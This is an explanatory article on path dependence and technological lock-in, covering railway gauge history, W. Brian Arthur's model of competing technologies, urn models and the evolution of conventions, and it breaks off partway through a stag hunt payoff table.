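# Path dependence, technological paradigms and lock-in to inferior practices

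## What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Economists, historians and political scientists use the term mostly for technologies, standards and institutions. Early adopters pick one of several workable options, often for reasons that soon stop mattering, and later adopters find it easier to follow them than to choose afresh. An inferior option may therefore prevail over a better one and stay in use for generations. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how often this happens.

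Railway track width is a good first example because many countries and companies built their railways separately and left records of their choices.

### The railway gauge

Railway gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. In 2000, 58.2 percent of the world's railways used the most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm), and 12.8 percent used the second most common, the 5-foot gauge of the former Soviet Union. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives these figures in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001), where he also traces the origin of the 4-foot-8.5-inch gauge.

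In the late eighteenth century, Britain's mining districts had primitive railways of many different widths. The engineer George Stephenson made his early experiments with steam locomotives on a small group of lines that carried coal to the river Tyne near Newcastle and happened to have a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. He kept that gauge, plus half an inch to give the wheel flanges more room, for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 as the first railway designed entirely for steam. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had not proposed the gauge but had "adopted" the one used in his home region. The rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester contract treated the steam railway as a new engineering problem and proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If that team had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade on a different tramway, the line would almost surely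 have had a different gauge.

The gauge then spread by copying. Lines that branched off towards Yorkshire, Birmingham and London used the same gauge so that traffic could run through. Stephenson and his pupils took it to other regions, engineers with no tie to him accepted it as part of best practice, and for a short time Parliament wrote it into the acts that authorised new railways. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted it in the 1830s, in some places by building track to fit British locomotives.

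The Stephenson gauge spread less smoothly in North America. According to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000), three engineers from the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad visited England in 1829 and widened their planned gauge from 4 feet 6 inches to 4 feet 8.5 inches so that their line could take cars of the Liverpool and Manchester's dimensions. Other visitors brought back only a rough idea of the width, and New York's railroad commissioners recommended "about five feet" in 1832. Ohio got a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of one early line liked the whistle of a surplus New Jersey locomotive, bought it and built their track to fit. Between the late 1830s and the early 1860s the Stephenson gauge fell from 87 to 44 percent of newly built mileage, and by the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with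 its own prevailing gauge. Stephenson's early lead was therefore not enough to make his gauge standard across the continent. Railways linked up the separate Stephenson regions and converted the others, the South last in 1886, because the growth of long-distance traffic, especially Midwestern grain bound for the coast, had made changes of gauge along the route too expensive.

Russia's 5-foot gauge goes back to a similar lack of foresight. Lotysz's *Choosing a standard* quotes George Whistler, the American consultant on the Moscow to St Petersburg line, who saw no need to match the Stephenson gauge to connect with other railways. That need arose within a generation, when Russia's network reached Russian-ruled Poland, where the track already used the Stephenson gauge.

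### Standards, sponsors and small events

A standard is a specification that many users share by law, agreement or habit. Stephenson's gauge became a standard in all three ways, at different times and places. It never had a sponsor, meaning a firm or body that owns or promotes an option and can profit from its spread. Nobody owned the rights to its width of 4 feet 8.5 inches. The VHS video format did have a sponsor, the Japanese company JVC. This matters because a sponsor can cut prices or recruit allies to get its option started.

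The whistle in Ohio and Stephenson's early workplace are examples of what the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, called small events. He defined these as events and conditions that lie outside an observer's knowledge and are too fine-grained for the observer's model to capture. For example, a theory of railways based on engineering, terrain and traffic would leave out which colliery first employed George Stephenson. "Small" refers to this level of detail, so a small event can still have large effects.

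Puffert built a computer model to see how far one such event could reach. It has 256 local railway lines on a square grid, built in random order, and two gauges, broad and narrow. A line that chooses gauge G gets the value

V(G) = D(G) + E(G),

where D is the line's own technical opinion of the gauge and E is the benefit of connecting with others. The difference of opinion between the two gauges is worth at most 0.5. Each neighbouring line of the same gauge is worth 1.0, and each line in the connected network a further 0.08, so a single neighbour outweighs the strongest preference. Once the grid is full, a line may convert, but only if its gain in connections exceeds a cost of 10.

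In one run of Puffert's simulation, the builders produced a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two separate narrow-gauge networks of 81 and 15. The 15-line network converted, while all but one of the 81 lines kept their gauge, which left the continent divided. Puffert then shifted the range of technical opinions by one ten-thousandth towards narrow and ran the same sequence again. One line changed its choice, and its later neighbours copied it, which joined the two narrow networks. Eventually every broad-gauge line converted to narrow.

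That run is dramatic, but the averages show the same effect. In 1,600 runs with no bias towards either gauge, 79 percent ended with a single gauge everywhere, so each gauge had roughly a 40 percent chance of taking the whole grid. When the first four of the 256 lines all had the same gauge, that chance more than doubled, to 87 percent. Puffert chose the numbers so that new lines would nearly always copy their neighbours, as real ones did, and this version of the model leaves out long-range foresight and bargaining between lines. The model is therefore better read as showing what copying implies than as separate evidence that copying occurred.

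### Why old choices persist

In a 2008 encyclopedia article on path dependence, Puffert distinguishes several reasons why an old choice can outlive the conditions that produced it. The least interesting is durable equipment. The owner of an obsolete machine will keep running it as long as that costs less than buying and running a new one. This persistence ends when the machine wears out. It cannot explain why the railway gauge has lasted, because none of the gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in service.

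The need for parts to fit one another better explains why a railway gauge persists. When a wagon wears out, its owner has to replace it with one that fits the existing track, and when the track wears out, the railway has to lay new track that fits the existing wagons. Railways almost never replace everything at once, so the gauge outlasts all the wagons and track built to it.

The remaining reason is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Each railway that adopted the Stephenson gauge gave the next one more lines to exchange traffic with. Economists call the benefit or loss that one user's choice brings to other users a network externality. This effect explains why the gauge spread into new regions and why it survived in old ones.

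The American economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, had earlier set out nearly the same list as the conditions under which a technology becomes locked in: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and quasi-irreversibility of investment. He developed them for the typewriter keyboard, and the third covers skills as well as machines, because a typist's training on one layout is also an investment that is hard to undo. Such investments create a switching cost, the expense of moving from one option to another. Interrelated parts make it impractical to switch piece by piece, and economies of scale put anyone who switches alone at a disadvantage. Together, these conditions mean that a change has to be large and involve many parties at once.

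The result is lock-in, a state in which no single adopter gains by leaving the prevailing option, even if another would serve all of them better. Britain's Great Western Railway used a 7-foot gauge because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed that good railways needed one and that his network could operate separately from its neighbours. The company paid to move goods between trains wherever the gauges met, and it lost traffic. It converted to Stephenson's gauge between 1868 and 1892.

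Switching costs also tend to grow the longer a switch is delayed. In Australia in the early 1850s, New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt the same gauge as it had planned, 5 feet 3 inches, then appointed a new chief engineer and changed its own plan to 4 feet 8.5 inches. Victoria had already ordered its equipment. Undoing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853, £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, treats this rise in the cost of exit as central to path dependence and expects it in laws and public programmes as much as in hardware.

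### Where increasing returns come from

Textbook markets mostly have diminishing returns, so an early lead shrinks. Arthur's page on *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectric power. A country has only so many good sites for dams, so each further plant costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. Under increasing returns an early lead reinforces itself, and Arthur traced this to four sources.

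Set-up costs are one source of increasing returns. A firm that spends $10 million on designing a machine and $100 on making each copy has an average cost of $1,100 if it sells 10,000 copies and $200 if it sells 100,000. A design that gets an early lead in sales can therefore undercut the others. Learning is another source. People who operate a technology find its faults, and engineers correct them in later versions. Arthur observed that supersonic aircraft improved quickly once actual designs had been flown for some time.

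To illustrate coordination effects, Arthur imagined an island where cars are introduced all at once, with no rule about which side of the road to drive on and no driver who prefers either. At first the proportion of drivers on each side fluctuates. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and the other drivers adopt it to avoid collisions. Expectations can have the same effect before any real lead exists. As David pointed out, if typists and typewriter buyers believe that a particular keyboard will prevail, they have reason to learn it and buy it now, which makes it prevail.

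These sources need not all be present in a given case. For railway gauge, the main one was coordination. Set-up costs mattered little, since manufacturers supplied locomotives and wagons in every major gauge and also built to order. Puffert found only a few lines whose gauge depended on what equipment was for sale.

Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argued that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, because any constraint that makes one choice crowd out another can have the same effect. His example is American health insurance. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped employers from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so they competed for workers by offering health insurance. The health system that developed catered to firms and made individual plans harder to sustain. Increasing returns contributed to this outcome, but the wage controls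 also explain much of it. Pierson prefers to reserve the term "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes, because he thinks looser use has made the idea less clear.

### History matters, and the worse option can win

The term "path dependence" is used for two claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that one has to know the history of a technology or an institution to explain its present state. The strong claim is that an inferior option can become dominant and remain so.

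Page distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long run. In parts of early Stuart England, for example, men took turns in elected office. The next holder of a seat depended on who had already held it, but over the years each eligible man held it about equally often. A process is called ergodic if its long-run result is the same whatever the early events were. David defined path-dependent processes as those that are not ergodic, so that events in the distant past, including accidents, have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

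Path dependence does not imply lock-in to an inferior practice. The side of the road that islanders drive on is a clear case of path dependence, but nobody is worse off for it. Lock-in to an inferior practice also requires that the options differ in merit and that nothing later corrects the choice.

By this test, the gauge offers only modest support for the strong claim. Most railway engineers would prefer a gauge wider than 4 feet 8.5 inches, and the president of the Burlington Northern Railroad said in 1978 that if the company were starting over, it would probably set the rails at least six feet apart. Another authority of the time thought the existing gauge was close to the best for general service. Those who favour a wider track do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. The variety of gauges caused much greater losses than the choice of this one, and Puffert attributes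 those losses mainly to builders' inability to foresee how far their networks would reach. He does not argue that the builders chose wrongly given what they knew, or that markets have failed since. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the leading critics of the strong claim, would not count such a case as a failure, because nobody could have done better with the information available.

### From Veblen to evolutionary economics

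An older source of the idea is the American economist Thorstein Veblen's 1915 book on imperial Germany, which blamed Britain's undersized coal wagons on the terminals, tracks and sidings built to suit them. Britain had industrialised first and was held back by its early equipment. A small literature on interrelated equipment followed, and David contributed to it before he studied keyboards.

Arthur started from a different puzzle. Alfred Marshall had seen in 1890 that if several firms all enjoy increasing returns, one of them will take the market, but he could not say which, beyond "whatever firm first gets a good start". Others used increasing returns to explain economic growth, though often in very general terms, as Arrow recalled in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers. Arthur treated the build-up of a market as a random process over time, in which small events determine the winner.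 He set this out in a 1983 working paper for IIASA, a research institute in Austria, but getting it into print took six years and 14 rewrites, and four leading journals rejected it. In the meantime, David published his keyboard article, which credited both Veblen and Arthur and gave the theory its most famous illustration. Arthur's paper, published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has over 13,000 citations. David later applied the idea to his own profession, suggesting that economists resisted it because they had invested so much in their existing ways of thinking.

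Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms as following routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and doing research. A firm keeps its routines until results are disappointing, then searches for improvements starting from what it already does. Profitable firms grow, and their routines spread with them. This theory comes close to assuming that the past shapes the present, and evolutionary economists have welcomed Arthur's work as an alternative to models with a single equilibrium. But Arthur's adopters know the current payoff of every available technology and choose the best one for themselves rather than following routines, so any lock-in has to come from the returns to adoption and the order in which adopters arrive.

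## Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Arthur's deliberately simple model has two technologies, A and B, either of which can replace an outmoded one. A firm that adopts either does not need the other. In the 1890s, for instance, the steam engine, the electric motor and the petrol engine competed in this way to power the new automobile. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can set their prices or promote them.

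An adopter keeps its old equipment until it wears out, then has to choose A or B at once because it needs working machinery. It takes whichever is worth more to it at that moment and keeps it for good. The version it buys does not change, so later adoptions do not affect it.

In Arthur's model, equal numbers of two types of adopter choose between technologies A and B. R adopters naturally prefer A and S adopters prefer B, because their tastes, attitudes to risk or circumstances differ. An adopter's payoff from a technology has a fixed part and a part that depends on how many people have already adopted it, nA for A and nB for B.

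| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. Each earlier adoption adds r to the payoff of an R adopter and s to the payoff of an S adopter. Positive values of r and s mean increasing returns to adoption, negative values diminishing returns, and zero constant returns.

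The only element of chance in the model is when each adopter's old equipment wears out. An observer who knows every number in the table still does not know these dates, which are the model's small events. Since the two types are equally common, the order of adopters looks to the observer like a series of coin tosses, with R and S equally likely each time.

### The lead as a random walk

Suppose returns are increasing. An S adopter gives up its natural preference and takes A when aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB. Rearranged, the condition is

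nA - nB > (bS - aS) / s.

The left side is A's lead over B. The right side is the strength of the S adopter's preference divided by the value of one earlier adoption, so it gives the lead A needs to outweigh that preference. By the same steps, an R adopter gives up A and takes B when

nB - nA > (aR - bR) / r.

While the lead stays between these two thresholds, everyone follows their natural preference, so each R who arrives raises A's lead by one and each S lowers it by one. The lead is therefore a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin on each toss.

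But once A's lead is large enough to win over the S adopters, both types choose A, so every new arrival increases the lead and makes A more attractive. Mathematicians call this threshold an absorbing barrier because the walk cannot come back from it. A random walk between two such barriers, one for each technology, reaches one of them with probability one, so one technology eventually gets all the new adopters and its share of the total approaches 100 percent.

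Under diminishing returns the barriers have the opposite effect. If A gets far enough ahead, its payoff falls so much that even R adopters prefer B. Everyone then chooses whichever technology is behind, and the lead shrinks. These reflecting barriers keep the lead within fixed limits while the market grows, so each technology's share approaches one half.

Constant returns produce no barriers, because past adoptions do not affect anyone's choice. The lead has no upper limit, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically about 100, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50 percent.

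### The chance that A wins

Under increasing returns, the chance that A wins follows from the fairness of the coin. Suppose a gambler stops after gaining U coins or losing L coins. In a fair game the average gain is zero, so the probability P of stopping ahead satisfies P·U = (1 - P)·L, which gives P = L / (U + L). In Arthur's model U is the lead that A needs, (bS - aS)/s, and L is the lead that B needs, (aR - bR)/r. Substituting these gives

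P(A wins) = s(aR - bR) / [s(aR - bR) + r(bS - aS)].

(The 1983 working paper misprints the numerator.) A wins more often if its natural supporters are harder to tempt away than B's are.

Puffert gives a numerical version adapted from Arthur's 1989 paper. R adopters start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, S adopters have the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The preference is worth 2 and each adoption 0.1, so the threshold for either technology is a lead of 20 adoptions. If 80 people have adopted A and 60 have adopted B, an S adopter gets 16 from either. After one more adoption of A, all later adopters of both types choose A.

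By symmetry, each technology is equally likely to win. A fair random walk reaches a barrier after an average number of steps equal to the product of its distances to the two barriers, which here is 20 × 20, or about 400 adoptions. By then the winner typically has about 210 adopters and the loser 190. The market looks almost evenly divided, but no later adopter will choose the losing technology.

The order of arrival decides the outcome only when the two groups of adopters are nearly equal in size, which gives the technologies close to even odds. A modest majority is enough to make the result predictable. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for A's chance of winning when R adopters make up a share p of arrivals. With both barriers at 20, the chance is 1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^20), so A wins 69 percent of the time if R adopters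 are 51 percent of arrivals and 98 percent of the time if they are 55 percent.

### When all adopters are alike

Arthur's other well-known example does not involve chance. All adopters have the same tastes, and the payoff from either technology depends only on the number n who have already adopted it. The payoff is 10 + 0.1n for A and 4 + 0.3n for B.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
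|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The next compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. Everyone after that does the same, because A's payoff rises with each adoption while B's stays at 4. The two technologies would have equal payoffs after 30 adoptions each, and beyond that B's would be higher. If 100 people adopt A, their payoffs total 1,495, which is less than the 1,885 they would have received if all of them had adopted B. The total for B is 26 percent higher.

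Early adopters would have had to accept lower payoffs to produce that gain. The first 30 adopters of B would together have received 93 less than the first 30 adopters of A, while the next 70 would have received 483 more. The model contains no way for the later adopters to compensate the earlier ones.

Arthur considered giving early adopters a limited right to compensation from later users, much like a patent, but doubted that this would fully work. Latecomers could easily get round a right that covered only one version of a technology, and a right that covered a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring that technology.

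### Arthur's four properties

Arthur compared the three kinds of returns on four properties. An outcome is efficient, roughly, if none of the options passed over would have paid better. It is flexible if a small change in one technology's payoff at any stage can alter how many people later choose it. It is predictable if an observer who knows the payoffs can forecast the market shares with an error that shrinks to zero as the market grows. It is ergodic if the small events do not affect the eventual shares.

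| Returns to adoption | Barriers | Necessarily efficient | Necessarily flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Reflecting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Absorbing | No | No | No | No |

Under constant returns, flexibility fails for a trivial reason. R adopters always choose A and S adopters always choose B, so a small subsidy changes nobody's choice. Under increasing returns, all four properties can fail, but not necessarily together, and they fail differently in Arthur's two numerical examples.

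The example with 10 and 8 is unpredictable and non-ergodic, but Puffert points out that the choice between A and B does not affect overall efficiency. Neither technology is best for everybody. The example with identical adopters is inefficient and inflexible, but anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that A will win, and the order of arrival makes no difference.

With a small change to the first example, an unlucky order of arrival can produce an outcome that is worse for the adopters as a group. Suppose R adopters initially get 14 from A instead of 10, with everything else unchanged. B now needs a lead of 60 to win them over, while A still needs a lead of only 20 to win over S adopters. A therefore wins three times in four, and B locks in the rest of the time. When B locks in, each R adopter gets 6 less than A would have given at the same level of adoption, while each S adopter gets only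 2 more.

The subsidy a government would need to persuade someone to choose B grows as more people adopt A, which illustrates inflexibility. In the example with identical adopters, a payment of just over 6 would persuade the first adopter to take B. After 100 people have adopted A, the next one gets 20 from A and 4 from B, so the payment has to exceed 16.

The timing of a subsidy matters just as much in the example with 10 and 8. A subsidy of 1 for every adopter of A, offered from the start, cuts the lead that A needs to 10 and raises the lead that B needs to 30, which increases A's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. If the government waits until B is 40 ahead, the same subsidy has no effect, because even R adopters still do better with B. Tomohara (2006), in *Which Product Will Survive To Be Standard?*, notes that a subsidy to one technology and a tax on the other move the barriers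 but do not remove them. Lock-in to the disfavoured technology remains possible, though the example suggests that an early subsidy can make it much less likely.

For this reason Arthur advised a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. He also warned about trying to keep two rivals in balance, as with road and rail freight. A small subsidy to the mode that has fallen behind will not revive it, and a large one may drive out the mode that was ahead. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) reports simulations that are consistent with this. Lock-ins usually survived even when the strength of the returns changed by orders of magnitude. When a change was big enough to break a lock-in, the market generally switched to the other technology, though it sometimes returned to a balance if it was large enough.

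The outcome of Arthur's model is unpredictable in a limited sense. An observer knows that one technology will take the market and can calculate the odds, but cannot forecast whether a given technology's share will end up near 0 or near 100 percent. Arthur concluded more broadly that even an economic forecaster who knew every supply and demand condition would miss the small events, which increasing returns can magnify.

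Because of non-ergodicity, historians cannot always explain a technology's success by its superiority. Arthur argued that this explanation is safe only under constant or diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, a technology may be better now because more people adopted it earlier, as may be true of gasoline cars, which displaced steam cars. He expected the past to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that might have done as well. His purest example is the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, whose hand runs anticlockwise. Clockmakers dropped that convention after about 1550, although clockwise hands have no evident advantage in telling the time.

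### Which assumptions carry the result

Several of the model's simplifications do not matter much. Arthur found the same behaviour with any number of technologies, with unequal numbers of R and S adopters, and with payoffs that also depend on how many people have adopted the rival. With a finite number of adopters, the walk may end before it reaches a barrier, so lock-in is likely but not certain. A head start works like a subsidy. If ten people adopt A before B is available, the walk begins 10 steps from A's barrier and 30 from B's, and A wins 75 percent of the time in the example with 10 and 8.

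Other assumptions matter more to the result, and critics have challenged the one about foresight most. Arthur's adopters consider only a technology's current payoff. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis asked what the identical adopters would do if they could see the whole payoff table. Suppose first that every user's payoff rises as others join, as with a communication standard. If everyone knows that more than 30 people will adopt, and everyone knows that the others know it, they can all choose B from the start, and no one has a reason to choose A instead.

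If each payoff is fixed at the moment of adoption, as Arthur intended, an informed adopter would prefer to wait, because later adopters get higher payoffs. But if everyone waits, neither technology gets started. Arthur's model avoids this problem by assuming that adopters choose as soon as their old equipment fails. This assumption is reasonable for a mill with a broken machine, but less so for someone buying a gadget for the first time. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the example needs adopters who know a good deal about current payoffs and almost nothing about future ones.

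But foresight does not always help the better technology. If adopters care about who will join them later, their expectations can be self-fulfilling, as with David's typists, and Arthur observed that such expectations may rest on very little. The abstract of Arthur (1989) states that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. In the example with 10 and 8, suppose that a lead of 10 convinces everybody that the leader will become the standard. If that belief is enough to win over the other camp, the barriers move in from 20 to 10, and the average wait before lock-in falls from 400 adoptions to 100. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, treats inherited conditions and self-fulfilling beliefs as rival explanations of how an economy with several possible long-run outcomes arrives at one of them. So foresight can rescue B if adopters know the payoffs and expect each other to act on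 them, but if they only watch each other, it speeds up lock-in to whichever technology is ahead.

Arthur excluded sponsors from the 1983 model by assuming that both technologies are open to all, and he listed strategic behaviour among the open questions. A sponsor's price cut changes the arithmetic in the same way as the government subsidy described above. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, write that sponsorship brings the barriers closer and makes lock-in happen sooner. In the linear model, however, it brings only the sponsored technology's barrier closer and moves the rival's further away. Sponsorship thus changes the odds but does not remove lock-in. The main reply to the example with identical adopters is that an owner of B could subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones.

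Lock-in is certain in Arthur's model only if returns never level off. Suppose that in the example with 10 and 8 each technology stops improving after 50 adoptions. If both reach 50 before either has pulled 20 ahead, R adopters get 15 from A and 13 from B from then on, S adopters get the reverse, and the two technologies share the market. If improvement stops after fewer than 20 adoptions, it is never worth as much as the preference of 2, and nobody switches. Arthur made the general point that the market can end up shared when returns level off at different heights for different technologies.

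Lock-in can still occur when returns level off. In a footnote, Arthur described payoffs that follow a learning curve towards the same ceiling for both technologies. The technology that is ahead is always slightly nearer the ceiling, and the adopters in his model respond to any difference, so the barriers stay where they were. Real buyers might well ignore a difference of a thousandth of a percent.

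Endlessly rising returns are not enough to produce a monopoly either. If each payoff in the same example rises with the natural logarithm of one plus the number of earlier adoptions, it keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly. S adopters then switch to A only when A has about 7.4 times as many adopters as B. After 1,000 adoptions A would need a lead of about 760, but a fair random walk has typically moved only about 32 steps from its start. Lock-in therefore needs a lopsided start, such as seven R adopters in a row. Arthur noted in 1983 that the walk may never reach the barriers if they widen fast enough as the market grows.

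Bassanini and Dosi, in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, conclude that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a technological monopoly. The outcome depends on how strong the returns are compared with the differences among adopters. In cotton spinning, manufacturers differed in the qualities of cotton they had access to. The ring frame worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the older spinning mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range. The two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

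Those differences are rather stark in Arthur's model because neither of his two types is close to indifferent. He expected that with many types, the sharp barriers would give way to a gradual shift to the leader as its lead grew. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel simulated a version of this with 500 adopters whose preferences follow a bell curve, so that most lean only slightly one way. The early phase of pure chance then disappears, because past adoptions can sway nearly indifferent people from the second arrival onwards. They also switched off the increasing returns at various points in a run and concluded that there is no lock-in unless some stabilising returns continue to favour joining the majority.

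Letting adopters reverse their choices would not by itself end a lock-in. If an S adopter who took A could choose again while A's lead was still past the threshold, A would still give the higher return, and an adopter acting alone would choose it again. The outcome changes only if many adopters switch together or some choose against their own immediate interest, and Arthur allowed neither. Tomohara reviews later models in which a few adopters choose at random, whether by mistake or as an experiment. These choices let a better technology catch up from behind, and in the long run the market reaches it whatever the early events were. This may take a very long time. How long a lock-in lasts depends on how strongly the existing shares attract each new adopter, which economists have studied with random processes known as urn models.

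## Urn models and how long a lock-in lasts

An urn model represents a market as a container of coloured balls, where each ball is an adoption and each colour a technology. The simplest version, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colour with more balls is therefore more likely to be drawn next.

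After three draws, the urn may have gained 0, 1, 2 or 3 red balls. The order red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders "red, white, red" and "white, red, red" each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The probability of gaining two reds is therefore 3/12, or 1/4, and each of the other three counts also has probability 1/4. In general, any particular order of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n - k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n - k)!) such orders, so every value of k has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

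Each run nevertheless settles down. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw moves the red share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Early draws matter far more. The colour drawn first has a three-in-four chance of ending up in the majority, although the two colours started out identical.

Pólya's urn is path dependent, but neither colour ever drives out the other. Lock-in requires a stronger pull towards the leader.

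### The general urn

In the general urn, the chance that the next ball is red can be any function f of the current red share x. Pólya's urn is the special case f(x) = x. If the urn holds n balls, the expected change in the red share at the next draw is

(f(x) - x) / (n + 1).

The share therefore tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x, which is where the curve of f lies above the diagonal, and to fall where the curve lies below it. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the resulting theorem. If f is continuous and meets the diagonal at only a few separate points, the share settles at one where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, because the share tends to return there after a small deviation. A crossing from below to above repels the share. Hill, Lane and Sudderth published the model in 1980, and Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski arrived at it independently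 in 1983.

Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, and when red's share is x, the chance that the next ball added is red is f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 - x)²). This rule squares the odds, so if red leads by 3 to 1, its odds of gaining the next ball are 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. The chance of adding a red ball equals red's current share only when that share is 0, 1/2 or 1. An even split is unstable because a small lead tends to grow. At a share of 51 percent, for example, the chance of another red is already 52 percent. The share therefore settles at 0 or 1 in the long run, and one colour takes the whole market.

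Although a monopoly is certain, it can take a long time to form. Suppose the urn holds 510 red and 490 white balls. Red wins only about 86 percent of the time, whereas a lead of 20 was enough to lock in the winner in Arthur's random-walk example. If the share followed its expected path from there, red would reach three quarters of the market only after about 33,000 adoptions.

Arthur's random walk can be written as an urn whose function changes as the market grows. When the thresholds are 20 adoptions, the chance of another A is one half while the lead is below 20, one if A leads by 20 or more, and zero if B does. A lead of 20 is a 60 percent share after 100 adoptions but only 50.1 percent after 10,000, so the flat stretch in the middle of the function narrows and the curve approaches a single step at one half. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls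 in a Generalized Urn Scheme*, allow for functions that change in this way and approach a fixed limit, as well as for more than two colours and several balls added at a time.

### Imperfect copying

The urn can also represent adopters who do not know the whole market. In another of Arthur's models, each new buyer asks an odd number of earlier buyers, at least three, which product they chose and buys the one that most of them named. If each new buyer asks three, the chance of buying A is m(x) = 3x² - 2x³, where x is A's share. A 3-to-1 lead then gives A an 84 percent chance of the next sale, and one product always ends up with a monopoly.

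Giovanni Dosi, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski extended these models in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (1991) to study imperfectly informed adopters, adopters divided into separate groups, and final market shares that depend on firms' pricing. In their 1994 model, as *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) describes it, each customer follows the majority of the sample only with some probability and otherwise buys the other product. This small change can eliminate the monopoly or the path dependence.

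| Rule for the next adopter | Chance of choosing A at share x | Where A's share can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's urn | x | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Squared odds | x² / (x² + (1 - x)²) | 0 or 1 |
| Majority of three | m(x) | 0 or 1 |
| Majority of three, followed 90 percent of the time | 0.1 + 0.8m(x) | About 15 or 85 percent |
| Majority of three, followed 80 percent of the time | 0.2 + 0.6m(x) | One half |

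When 90 percent of customers follow the majority, early events still decide which product dominates, but the loser keeps about 15 percent of the market. For samples of three, early events have this lasting effect only if customers follow the majority more than five sixths of the time. Below that, the market ends evenly split whatever happened at the start, so the process is ergodic.

Yet an ergodic market can look locked in for a very long time. Suppose that 80 percent of buyers are followers and that A has 60 percent of the first 100 sales. If A's share then follows its expected path, it is still about 54 percent after a million sales. An observer who saw only those sales could easily mistake a slow return to equality for a lasting advantage.

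Urn models usually assume that all the options exist from the beginning. Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, call these "closed world" models and examine a version, first proposed by Fred Hoppe, that adds a black ball. Drawing it adds a ball of a new colour, which represents a new option. The black ball's share of the urn shrinks as the market grows, so new colours soon become rare: about 7 appear in the first 1,000 draws and only about 7 more in the next 999,000. In Marengo and Zeppini's own version, each new colour gets a random quality score, and one that scores at least the average also adds another black ball. Innovation then continues, and newer options eventually overtake old leaders. This result assumes that successful innovations make further innovation more likely, which may be true of some technologies but not others.

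### When adopters err or choose again

In an urn model, every adoption counts forever, so moving the share takes an increasing number of unusual choices as the market grows. This is why the customers who go against their samples in the 90 percent example never reverse the market's long-run direction. If a group of fixed size keeps choosing again, however, a large enough cluster of mistakes can turn the minority option into the majority one.

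Two papers from 1993 analysed this process for conventions, meaning options that people choose because they expect others to choose them. In Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, players see an incomplete sample of past choices, choose the best reply to it and occasionally make a mistake. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, successful strategies spread through a finite population while random changes of strategy, called mutations, continue. No convention is permanent in either model, but when mistakes or mutations are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one convention, which economists call stochastically stable.

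The stable convention may be the worse one. In an essay on Young's theory, Bokrantz uses the stag hunt game. With its two strategies relabelled as technologies A and B, a user's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| User has A | 4 | 0 |
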